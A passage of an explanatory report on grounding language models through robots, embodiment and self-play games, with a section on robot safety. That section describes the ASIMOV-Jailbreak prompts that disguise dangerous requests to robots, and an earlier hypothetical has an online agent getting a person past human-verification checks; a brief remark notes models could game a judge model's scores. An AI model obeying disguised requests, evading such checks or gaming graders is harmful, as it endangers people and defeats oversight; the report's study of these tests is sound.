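The training was imitation learning. Thirteen robots had recorded demonstrations in an office kitchen over 17 months, and RT-2 learned to predict the next movement token in those recordings. Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1, a much smaller model that had learned from the same recordings without the web training. These are the success rates in percent, with RT-2 in its largest version:

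| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions from the recordings | 92 | 91 |
| New objects, harder cases | 43 | 62 |
| New backgrounds, harder cases | 9 | 48 |
| New surroundings, harder cases | 14 | 35 |
| Average over all new conditions | 32 | 62 |

Web training made no difference to success on familiar tasks but nearly doubled it in new conditions. Model size alone doesn't explain the improvement. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 succeeded 9% of the time in new conditions when it started from random parameters and learned only from the robot recordings, compared with 42% when it started from the web-trained model.

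RT-2 could also follow instructions that used ideas it had learned from the web and that were missing from the recordings, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, or a can to the person with glasses. On such tests, the largest version succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. But it learned movements only from the recordings, not from the web. It couldn't wipe with a towel or fold one, and it was poor at grasping things by a particular part, so it might choose the right mug but fail to take it by the handle.

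This is a stronger form of sensorimotor grounding than SayCan's, because one network connects the word, the image and the movement. That connection still doesn't settle whether the word refers to anything, for the reasons Coelho Mollo and Millière give about sensory links in general.

### Smooth movement and lost language

Producing movements one token at a time is slow. The largest RT-2 model ran at one to three steps per second. A later token-based model from the company Physical Intelligence needed about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement, which is longer than the about 0.4 seconds a mug takes to fall from a kitchen table to the floor.

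Many newer models therefore add a separate, smaller network, often called an action expert, that produces a short series of movements all at once. It takes as input the language model's internal states after that model has processed the images and the instruction. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence's model π0 generates these movements with a technique called flow matching.

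In training, a program takes a recorded movement a, draws a random number ω, and mixes the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The action expert receives x and has to predict the difference ω − a. For example, if the recorded movement is 3 centimetres and the random number is −1, the halfway mixture is 1 and the correct prediction is −4. To produce a movement, the robot starts from a random number and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference. Starting from −1 and subtracting a quarter of −4 each time, it gets 0, 1, 2 and 3. The real network does this for all joints and all moments in the series at once.

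The random start is useful when several movements would work. If a robot can reach around a bottle on the left or the right, the average of the two movements would knock the bottle over. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left and others to the right.

During training, gradients (the numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the error) normally flow back from the action expert into the language model. But the action expert starts with random parameters, so its early gradients are unreliable and can overwrite what the language model learned from the web. When Driess, Springenberg and colleagues told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

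Their remedy is to block those gradients. As *FineART* (2026) explains, this changes which parameters an error updates but not what the model computes, so the action expert can still read the language model's internal states. The language model still has to learn something about robots. When Driess, Springenberg and colleagues kept all its parameters fixed, the robot had a success rate of 0%. So they also trained it to predict movements as tokens, as RT-2 does, and to answer general questions about images. When the robot acts, it uses only the action expert's smooth movements.

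The new method increased the computation needed for training by about 20%, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The new method also did better than all the alternatives at putting household items in a drawer in a place that was not in the training data. On a tabletop robot, it scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

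The robot still ignored instructions sometimes, which Driess, Springenberg and colleagues attribute to correlations in the training data. If every recording with a dirty mug on the counter shows a robot putting it in the sink, the model can learn to predict the movement from the image alone, without using the words. An action expert also can't recover a distinction that the language model has lost. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two recent systems, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert gets the scene and the instruction only through the language model.

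### The robots of 2026

Google DeepMind's newest robots, like SayCan, divide planning from movement. One Gemini model plans the task and follows its progress, and a vision-language-action model moves the body. The version from July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2, controls a whole humanoid robot, "from feet to fingertips", as Parada (2026) puts it in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives Google's success rates:

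| Robot | Task | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Closing a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |

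A language model can describe screwing in a bulb about as easily as unscrewing one, but screwing one in is much harder for a robot, probably because it first has to line up the thread.

The planning model was 91.3% accurate at identifying when an action should end, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. It was worse at judging how far along a task was, choosing correctly among five stages, from just started to nearly finished, 57.4% of the time.

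Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and handling liquids with a pipette. Its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a task with a 36% success rate would rise to 72% at most.

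Apollo 2 robots running the new model also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They moved loose parts from bins into trays in the order each car needed, with a success rate of 96%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* quotes Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, as saying that the remaining 4% will be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, added that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy at a few tasks and competence at many.

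The training combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated attempts that Gemini 4 Argon generated from camera recordings of real scenes. According to Infobae, the training also used 5,000 hours of touch data from robots handling objects.

A production line is much more predictable than a stranger's kitchen, so the 96% is weak evidence of how the robot would do in a home it has never seen. The closest evidence is from the older tests in new places. RT-2 scored 35% in its harder new surroundings, which were office desks. Physical Intelligence's 2025 method did better than its rivals at household chores in places it hadn't trained in, and training on web images alongside the robot data helped it most with unfamiliar objects.

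### Does robot training improve language?

Robots clearly benefit from what their models learned from text and images. Robot training could also improve the model's language or general reasoning, but that needs a separate test.

The best-known claim of such a benefit comes from *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023). The PaLM-E model converts a camera image into vectors of the same length as PaLM's word vectors and inserts them into the text, so that a question can refer to "what happened between" two pictures. The model outputs text, which for robot control is the next step of a plan, and a separate program carries out that step.

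Driess, Xia and colleagues report "positive transfer": training on many kinds of data together gave better results than training on each alone. In one test, PaLM-E planned how to grasp and stack blocks after seeing only 320 examples of each task. When trained only on data from the test robot, it succeeded 31% of the time at grasping and 33% at stacking. Adding data from other robots and a large amount of web data raised these rates to 74% and 75%.

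Only 8.9% of this mixture was robot data, so most of the transfer probably went from web data to robot tasks. The language model's parameters stayed fixed in this comparison, so learning about robots could not have improved its reasoning. The improvement came from the part of the system that converts images into vectors.

Training on text did help with planning in a version of the blocks test where models practised with three to five blocks and then had to plan with eight. The system planned correctly 91% of the time for grasping and 89% for stacking when it used a language model trained on text, compared with 25% and 7% when it used the same kind of network without text training.

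Training PaLM-E on images and robot data weakened its language ability. Driess, Xia and colleagues let the language model's parameters change during this training and tested it on 21 ordinary language benchmarks. The smallest PaLM-E lost 87.3% of the original PaLM's performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost 3.9%. Because robots supplied so little of the data, the training on images may have caused most of the loss.

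Using a larger model limits such forgetting. Keeping the language model's parameters fixed prevents it completely, and this often worked well for PaLM-E, which only had to write plans. It failed for Physical Intelligence, whose model had to produce the movements. Mixing in the original web data also helps. The largest RT-2 succeeded 52% of the time in new conditions after training on robot data alone and 63% when web data was mixed in, although a smaller version improved only from 42% to 44%. The laboratory robot model described in *LabVLA* (2026) blocks the action expert's gradients because they weaken the model's ability to follow instructions and recognise rare instruments.

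These remedies preserve what the model had already learned, which is different from improving it. The largest PaLM-E set a record on a test of picture questions that require outside knowledge, but Driess, Xia and colleagues had no matching model trained without robot data to compare it with. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same web data, give one robot recordings and the other an equal amount of other data, and then test both on problems that involve no robot. None of these experiments did that. So there is good evidence that robot training improves control, some evidence that it damages language ability unless developers take precautions, and no controlled evidence that it improves language ability or general reasoning.

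### Does intelligence need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition would expect robot training to matter more than this, because they hold that an intelligent system must act in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define embodiment as a spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols. Their definition of grounding combines what this report calls referential and functional grounding.

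They define intelligence as having four properties, and argue that a program without a body could have each of them:

- **Motivation.** An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others. Symbols alone provide no ranking, so it must come from outside, but it can come from a digital environment.
- **Prediction.** Language models predict text very well, which Ma and Narayanan take as proof that prediction needs neither grounding nor a body.
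- **Understanding of causes.** An agent learns what its actions change by acting and observing the results. The environment has to follow consistent rules but needn't be physical.
- **Learning from experience.** This requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve on them. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

Three of the four properties need grounding and none needs a body, so the paper concludes that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment. Its example is a hypothetical language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. The model could sell software, compare the returns from different kinds of work and do more of what pays best. A cooperative person would carry out its instructions when, for example, a website required proof that the user was human.

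One objection is that the definition settles the question in advance. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. That task involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word. Ma and Narayanan reply that a sense of how physical things behave may well require a body, but that an agent can reach its goals in a digital environment without one. Someone who considers that sense central to intelligence would add it to the definition as a fifth property.

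Defenders of embodiment can also challenge the properties on the list. Some biologists and neuroscientists trace motivation to a living thing's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just a very difficult goal, which a sufficiently rich digital task could replace. Their argument works if motivation means having and pursuing a goal. It doesn't answer someone who thinks the outcome has to matter to the agent, as hunger matters to an animal, but it isn't clear that an agent needs this to solve problems well.

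Their account of causes is too strict in claiming that a program that only manipulates symbols, without interaction, could not generalise beyond its training. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned purely by imitation how to experiment in new cases, so it needed interaction only to apply the method.

The definition also doesn't specify how much of each property a system needs. GLAM's small agent had all four properties to some degree, yet it failed most of the time when its commands were reworded. If it counts as intelligent, the definition covers very modest systems. If it doesn't, Ma and Narayanan need to set a threshold, and a defender of embodiment could then argue that only a system with a body can meet it. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build, but they regard this as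 a practical obstacle.

They also count human ratings of a model's answers as grounding. On that view, ordinary chatbots are already partly grounded, so the requirement rules out less than it seems to.

The robot experiments fit Ma and Narayanan's position fairly well. RT-2 didn't need a body to learn what "smallest" means or to recognize who is wearing glasses, and PaLM-E planned better because its language model had been trained on a great deal of text. But neither could have learned from text how to move an arm. A body seems necessary for motor skill, but nobody has yet shown that it is necessary for understanding words or planning.

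### When a harmless sentence becomes a harmful act

Nothing happens when a chatbot writes "put the stick by the armchair away in the cupboard", but a robot that does it will strand the stick's owner if they can't stand up without it. A filter that looks for dangerous words would miss this, because the harm depends on the room and the people in it.

SayCan scores a skill by multiplying how useful it seems by how likely it is to succeed. The score doesn't account for whether the action could hurt someone, so putting away a walking stick may score well even if someone needs it to walk. An engineer could multiply in a third estimate, the chance that the action hurts nobody, but the system would have to learn that from somewhere too.

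RT-2 has a different weakness in that it can't object to a robot task or ask a question about it. Brohan and colleagues restrict its output to movement tokens during these tasks, so it can stop but can't write a refusal as a chatbot can. Robot training could also weaken refusals that a model had learned earlier. The experiments on forgetting measured language ability and whether robots followed instructions, so they don't show whether this happens.

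Google DeepMind uses several layers of protection. Webtekno's *Google, Robotlar İçin Yeni Yapay Zekâ Modelini Duyurdu* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 puts the robot into a safe posture when it detects that a person is too close. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also reasons about physical hazards while it works and steers the robot away from them. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports that this improved the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. These figures don't show how often a robot is still unsafe, because a 43% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

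With version 2.5, Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts that try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous by disguising the request. Reports of the results differ:

| Report | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics ER 2, the earlier planning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT之家 | 99.5% resisted | 82% resisted |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 98.8% resisted | 73.5% resisted |

Both show a large improvement. UA.News reports 1,500 prompts, so a rate of 98.8% would mean about 18 worked. Someone who can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 70%.

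The test covers only deliberate trickery, but the person who asks a robot to tidy away a walking stick may mean no harm. It also measures only which requests the planning model accepts, and a robot with an acceptable plan can still hit someone with its arm. Preventing that requires fast reactions, and UA.News notes that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its responses. An emergency stop therefore has to work on the robot itself, without waiting for the model.

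## Playing games against copies of itself

A fixed task is the right difficulty for only part of a learner's training. Yu and colleagues got their best results by keeping the questions at a level where the model was right about half the time. An opponent of equal strength provides this level of difficulty automatically, because the learner wins about half its games. If the opponent is a copy of the learner, it improves whenever the learner does, so the games keep getting harder. Researchers call this self-play, and Go programs have used it to surpass the best human players.

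The reward is also simple, because the rules of the game determine who won. Nobody has to judge how good a move looked, and a player can't win at tic-tac-toe by sounding convincing. In that sense the reward is grounded, but only in the game.

A Go program trained by playing copies of itself can only play Go, but a language model can do other things, so researchers have asked whether practice at small games also makes it better at mathematics and science questions.

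### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum text games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards), and a negotiation game in which the players trade wood and gold that they value differently.

The same model plays both sides. Its prompt describes the game so far and specifies which seat it is playing. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and a program carries out the move and passes the turn to the other seat. For example, a model that holds the jack, the lowest card, should fold when it faces a bet. The jack can't win, so calling would lose two chips, while folding loses only the one it has already put in.

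Everything a player writes during a game receives the same reward, which comes only at the end: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This causes a problem when one side has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training would on average encourage whatever the first player wrote and discourage whatever the second player wrote, regardless of how well either played. These effects cancel out over enough games, but until then they make training erratic.

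SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average b for each game and seat, and subtracts it from the reward R:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

advantage = R − b

If the first player's average result is 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The second player's average is −0.4, so a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. Expected results therefore have less influence than surprising ones, and each player's advantages average out to zero.

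This correction was essential. Without it, the models' written reasoning shrank over roughly the first 200 training steps, from about 2,000 characters to only a move such as "bet". Their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, one of graduate-level science questions and one covering many academic subjects. They also trained copies of the models to imitate 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model. These are the average scores:

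| Starting model | Before training | After copying expert games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three, which are base models with little or no training beyond text prediction, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

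The games contain no chemistry or law, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the test of academic subjects rose from 47.2 to 58.5. The model must have become better at using what it already knew, or at presenting its answers. Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the total gain in its average over the eight tests, raising it to 43.4. Kuhn poker has only three cards and few facts to learn, so training on it probably strengthened a habit of careful reasoning that the model already had to some degree.

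Liu and colleagues looked for such habits by having GPT-4.1 classify 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems require it. The habits became more common and the mathematics scores rose during training, which is consistent with the habits carrying over from games to mathematics but doesn't prove that they did.

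Liu and colleagues also tried opponents that never changed. Playing against random moves did not improve the model's reasoning scores. Playing against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped less than self-play, although the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They conclude that the model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses, whereas self-play forced it to keep improving. The win rates alone don't support this, because a rising win rate against Gemini could reflect real improvement, and two copies that had both stopped learning would also split their games about evenly. The reasoning scores are better evidence that the changing opponent helped.

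### Making new games

Playing against a copy of itself makes a game harder for a model only up to a point. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a model can learn nothing more from a game that always ends in a draw. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, and the share of draws rose from 7–13% at the start to 25–31% at the end. Their main concern, though, was that people had written only a handful of games for this kind of training, so they had GPT-5 invent more. When they trained the same models on the larger set, draws made up only 5–15% of games at the end.

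GPT-5 first writes a game's rules in plain language, then fills in the parts of a program that determine which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. It can't change the rest of the program, which deals the cards, hides what each player isn't supposed to see and gives out the rewards. In one of the new games, a player who completes a straight line loses. In another, the hand whose total is closest to a target without going over wins.

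A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. GameSmith checks for this mainly by playing pairs of games with the same random seed and the same moves:

- If only the symbols change, the result must stay the same.
- If a rule changes, at least one result must change.
- If the opponent's hidden cards change, the player must see no difference until the cards are revealed.
- Qwen3-32B writes its own program from the same rules, without seeing GPT-5's, and both programs must give the same results.

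Simple programs that maximise their own score also play each game, and at least a quarter of these games must have a winner. This check revealed a trading game in which sensible players rarely traded.

To test the checks, Li and colleagues planted 30 errors in SPIRAL's games, and the checks caught them all. When the program declared the loser to be the winner, which would have taught the model to lose, only the comparison with the second program caught the error, because the rest of the game still worked. The comparison can't catch a misreading of the rules that both programs share, so they also checked ten of the accepted games against their written rules by hand. Eight matched exactly. One of the other two rounded its scores, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases.

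GameSmith uses 26 of the 80 games GPT-5 proposed, along with SPIRAL's three games. Variations in rules, size and symbols bring the total to 336 versions. The model plays each version only a few times, so SPIRAL's running averages would be unreliable. GameSmith instead estimates the expected result by combining the average result of the other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size, which it learns to make from all earlier games. The model normally plays each game five times in a batch, and the two estimates then get equal weight. If a player won three of the other four games and lost one, their average is 0.5. If the prediction is 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 rather than 1.

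GameSmith also adjusts the credit for each move according to how good the player's position was, so a winning move from a poor position counts for more than one from a nearly won position. SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same credit.

### The games, the teacher and the practice

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B, the teacher, which plays the new games against itself and writes out its reasoning. It then plays against itself. To find out what the games contribute, Li and colleagues replaced the material in the first stage, keeping the same teacher and, for every set that included reasoning, the same amount of text. One set of material consisted of ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. Another used the new games but left out the teacher's reasoning, so that the model learned only the moves. These are the average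 scores on 13 tests:

| Material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | GLM-4-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| New games, moves only | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Ordinary problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| New games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| New games, then self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

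The smallest model gained 19.4 points in total. Imitating the teacher on ordinary problems, without any games, would have given it 15.3 of them, or about four fifths. Using the new games as material added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4. SPIRAL's three games did no better than ordinary problems for this model, so the 1.7 points depended on having more varied games.

The teacher's contribution is harder to separate from the value of practising reasoning, because the model got both at once in the first stage. The teacher's moves alone did not help, so the benefit came from the written reasoning. SPIRAL's 10.5-point gain shows that practice can help a lot without a teacher, although that figure comes from a different set of tests. Self-play added much less after training with the teacher than it did on its own in SPIRAL, which suggests that the two partly teach the same thing.

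The 2.4-point gain from self-play calls for some caution. When advantages were estimated with SPIRAL's running averages, self-play on the new games raised the smallest model's score by only 0.2 points, so the estimation method mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues also chose among saved versions of the self-play models but always used the final version of the imitation models. They didn't compare self-play with an equal amount of trial and error on ordinary problems, so it isn't clear that the second stage needed an opponent.

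The variety of games seems to matter more than the number of game records. With the number of records held constant, increasing the kinds of game from 4 to 23 raised the smallest model's score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all the games included, using more than about 1,000 records made little difference.

Games also weren't the best training material for every model. Mistral scored 5.8 points higher after training on ordinary problems than on the new games, and SPIRAL's games left it slightly worse than before. But the smallest Qwen model got its best mathematics score from the new games, 45.7 compared with 40.6 from ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic players need to score hands and trades.

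### Rewarding how the model reasons

A player can win with the rule "kings usually win, so bet", which is useless outside poker, or by comparing the expected value of each option, which works for many problems. The final result doesn't distinguish between them. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, have GPT-4 read the game records and give two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would apply outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The new advantage is

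φ × (SPIRAL's advantage) + 0.2 ψ.

If a win counts as 0.6 in SPIRAL, with φ at 0.5 and ψ at 1, the new advantage is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. After a loss, the formula oddly gives the full penalty to a player that reasoned in general terms and almost none to one that relied on rules of thumb about poker.

Feng and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with SPIRAL's official code. On the eight tests from the SPIRAL paper, they report average scores of 33.1 before training, 37.5 after SPIRAL and 43.3 after STRATAGEM. STRATAGEM's 10.2-point gain is close to the 10.5 points SPIRAL originally reported, but SPIRAL gained only 4.4 points in the new runs. These runs used about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with about 200 for the original, which may explain SPIRAL's smaller gain.

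STRATAGEM's reward is less simple than one based only on the rules, because it also uses GPT-4's scores, and a model can learn to write what GPT-4 regards as general reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that two other AI models mostly agreed with GPT-4's scores. Human experts, who did not know which model had written what, also rated STRATAGEM's reasoning as more general than SPIRAL's.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and share the points. It gives credit for each turn according to the rewards that follow it, and compares players only with others in the same role. It also subtracts 10 points for an invalid move, more than a player could lose in any of the games, so training strongly favors writing moves in the right format.

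MARSHAL started with Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason. When the model worked alone, its average score on seven tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8, while a version trained with SPIRAL reached 63.8. About 1.7 of MARSHAL's 2.1 points came from a single test of algebra word problems, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Before this training, the model scored 80.7 on that test when several copies debated the answers, so it could already solve most of the problems. Its low score when working alone must have had a cause other than a lack of mathematical ability, possibly the format of its answers.

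MARSHAL helped more when several agents worked together, with an average gain of 3.5 points, apparently because the model had practiced with other players.

In 2022, Meta's researchers presented Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Its developers wanted it to win at Diplomacy, not to improve at anything else. Liu and colleagues describe it as a language model combined with a separate planning algorithm, which together reached human-level play. Because the language model didn't do the planning, Cicero's success is only weak evidence that the model had become a better reasoner.

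### How much has the model's reasoning improved?

The largest gains came in models that started out weak. Base models often don't finish their reasoning or give a clear answer, and many kinds of training could fix that. After SPIRAL training, the 4-billion-parameter base model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games. The instruction-trained version won 57.6% without any self-play. Self-play may therefore have given the base model much of what ordinary instruction training would have.

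Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. Before any game training, the same base model scored 73.4 on a set of 500 mathematics problems in the SPIRAL paper, 65.8 in the STRATAGEM paper and 63.2 in the GameSmith paper. This 10-point range is twice SPIRAL's improvement on that test.

GameSmith included a moves-only version partly to check whether learning the answer format explains the gains. This version doesn't settle the question, because it taught the models to answer without thinking. The smallest model gave its answer within the first 32 characters 99.9% of the time. Comparisons between models that all learned to reason before answering are more informative. In SPIRAL, self-play beat copying expert games by nearly 5 points with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the answer format probably explains little of that difference.

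The models may also have been trained on the test questions. New games don't contain them, and Li and colleagues removed 111 of 26,904 ordinary problems because they resembled test questions. But the base models' original training text may still have included some of the questions, and longer reasoning might help a model recall the answers. SPIRAL's results on a 2025 mathematics competition are reassuring because the problems came out only shortly before the model did. The score rose from 6.2% to 13.3%, but with 30 problems, that means about two more problems solved. STRATAGEM's most striking result, a rise from 10% to 20% on the 2024 competition, is three more correct answers.

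Even a real improvement may consist of more reliably finding solutions the model could already find. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem 5% of the time. Given 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model is much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it could already solve the problem before training.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested for this with a different kind of self-play, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and solves them. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts per problem. They did slightly worse when given many, though that difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model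 gives zero probability. Because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, in practice this limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up during training.

This result may not apply to games. SPIRAL and GameSmith report accuracy per attempt, which doesn't show whether a model can solve problems it could never solve before. A more reliable model is still useful, since people usually want the first answer to be right.

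In *AIPO*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to get past this limit by giving the model helpers instead of opponents. During training, the model can ask one agent to check a conclusion, another for background knowledge and a third to solve part of the problem. It learns from their replies as well as its own reasoning, and works alone afterwards. The paper reports that the trained model solves more problems with the same number of attempts. The agent that supplies knowledge uses the correct answer when writing its replies, so this method, unlike training on games, needs problems with known answers.

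All the models trained on games in these experiments have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and those that could already reason well gained little. There is good evidence that self-play can improve a small base model's reasoning outside the games, but only weak evidence that an opponent adds much to a model already well trained in reasoning.

### What the games do to words

None of these experiments tested whether games give words a richer meaning. In the negotiation game, "gold" stands for a quantity a program tracks, and learning to trade it well doesn't connect the word to the metal. A model can still gain functional grounding within a game, for example by learning what "call" does to its chips.

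GameSmith changes the names of cards and actions, and the way it displays the board, from one play to the next, so it can be used to check how firm that grounding is. A model that understood what each symbol does would play equally well whatever the symbols were. Li and colleagues estimated how much the smallest model's average results in the same game varied with these changes. The variance fell from 0.70 to 0.50 early in self-play and then stayed there. This is still large, since results range from −1 to 1 and a variance of 0.50 means a standard deviation of about 0.7. The estimate comes from only a few games at a time, but it suggests that the model still depended heavily on how a game was presented, much as GLAM's agent failed when "go forward" became "move ahead".

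Self-play also does little to make a model use words as people do. If it misinterprets an offer to trade wood for gold, its copy is likely to misinterpret it in the same way, and the game can continue without exposing the error.

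## How partners settle what words mean

Someone who misunderstands an offer to trade wood for gold usually finds out when the other person objects. Some philosophers think such exchanges also help determine what words mean, because a word gets its meaning from how a community of speakers uses it. If they are right, a language model may get more meaning from text than Harnad allowed, because text records how people use words.

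### Meaning as use

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right piece of stone. Wittgenstein called such activities language games. The assistant knows what "slab" means in this game if he knows what to do when he hears it.

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described how such a practice could arise without anyone explaining it in words. Suppose one person can see whether a mug is dirty, and another, in the next room, has to decide whether to run the hot water. The first can switch on a red or a blue light. Either colour would work equally well as the signal for a dirty mug, but once both people expect it to be red, neither gains by changing. Lewis called a stable but arbitrary arrangement like this a convention, and the situation a signalling game.

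Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that words get their meaning from norms for their use. He rejects Bender and Koller's assumption that they get it by corresponding to things. "This is a dog" means something because English speakers have norms about when it is correct to say it, and "tkr br drkg" means nothing because it has no such norms. These norms leave patterns in text, from which a model can infer them. On this view, the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for ordinary language, so models don't have to solve it.

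Gubelmann also adds two islanders, C and D, to the octopus story. They are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them long enough could give A good advice during the bear attack, although it had never touched a stick.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that the model's internal vectors still need to be about something. Gubelmann answers that Harnad's problem applies only to a system that thinks in an inner language of symbols. Philosophers proposed such a language to explain why people reason systematically, and in 2024 he saw little evidence that language models reason that way, though he concedes that new evidence could change this. Models have since become much better at systematic reasoning, which weakens this part of his argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière's question also doesn't depend on inner symbols, since one can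 ask what a neuron that responds to edges represents.

A more serious objection is that speakers can break a norm and be held responsible for breaking it. A man who picks his socks in the dark and always happens to get a matching pair conforms to the rule that socks should match, but he isn't following it. Schlangen (2022) raises this distinction and doubts that Lewis's conventions, which only coordinate behaviour, have the force of norms. A model that has learned the patterns in text may likewise conform to the norms of English without following them. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) similarly interprets John Searle's argument against machine understanding as a denial that language models can take part in meaningful exchanges at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* calls the models' reliance on human practice "epistemic parasitism".

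Gubelmann's argument explains well why a model's sentences mean something in English, but it doesn't show that the model means anything by them. If meaning something by a sentence depends on taking part in the practice of using the language, then it matters whether models do what participants do, such as asking for clarification and changing their wording when a partner misunderstands.

### Proposing, checking and repairing

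The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground. Suppose Ana asks for "the chipped mug". Ben asks, "The blue one?" and Ana corrects him, "No, the green one." Ben says "Got it", and both can then assume that "the chipped mug" means the green one. Clark and Brennan called this process grounding too, although it connects the two speakers' understanding of the words and needn't connect the words to the world in any new way.

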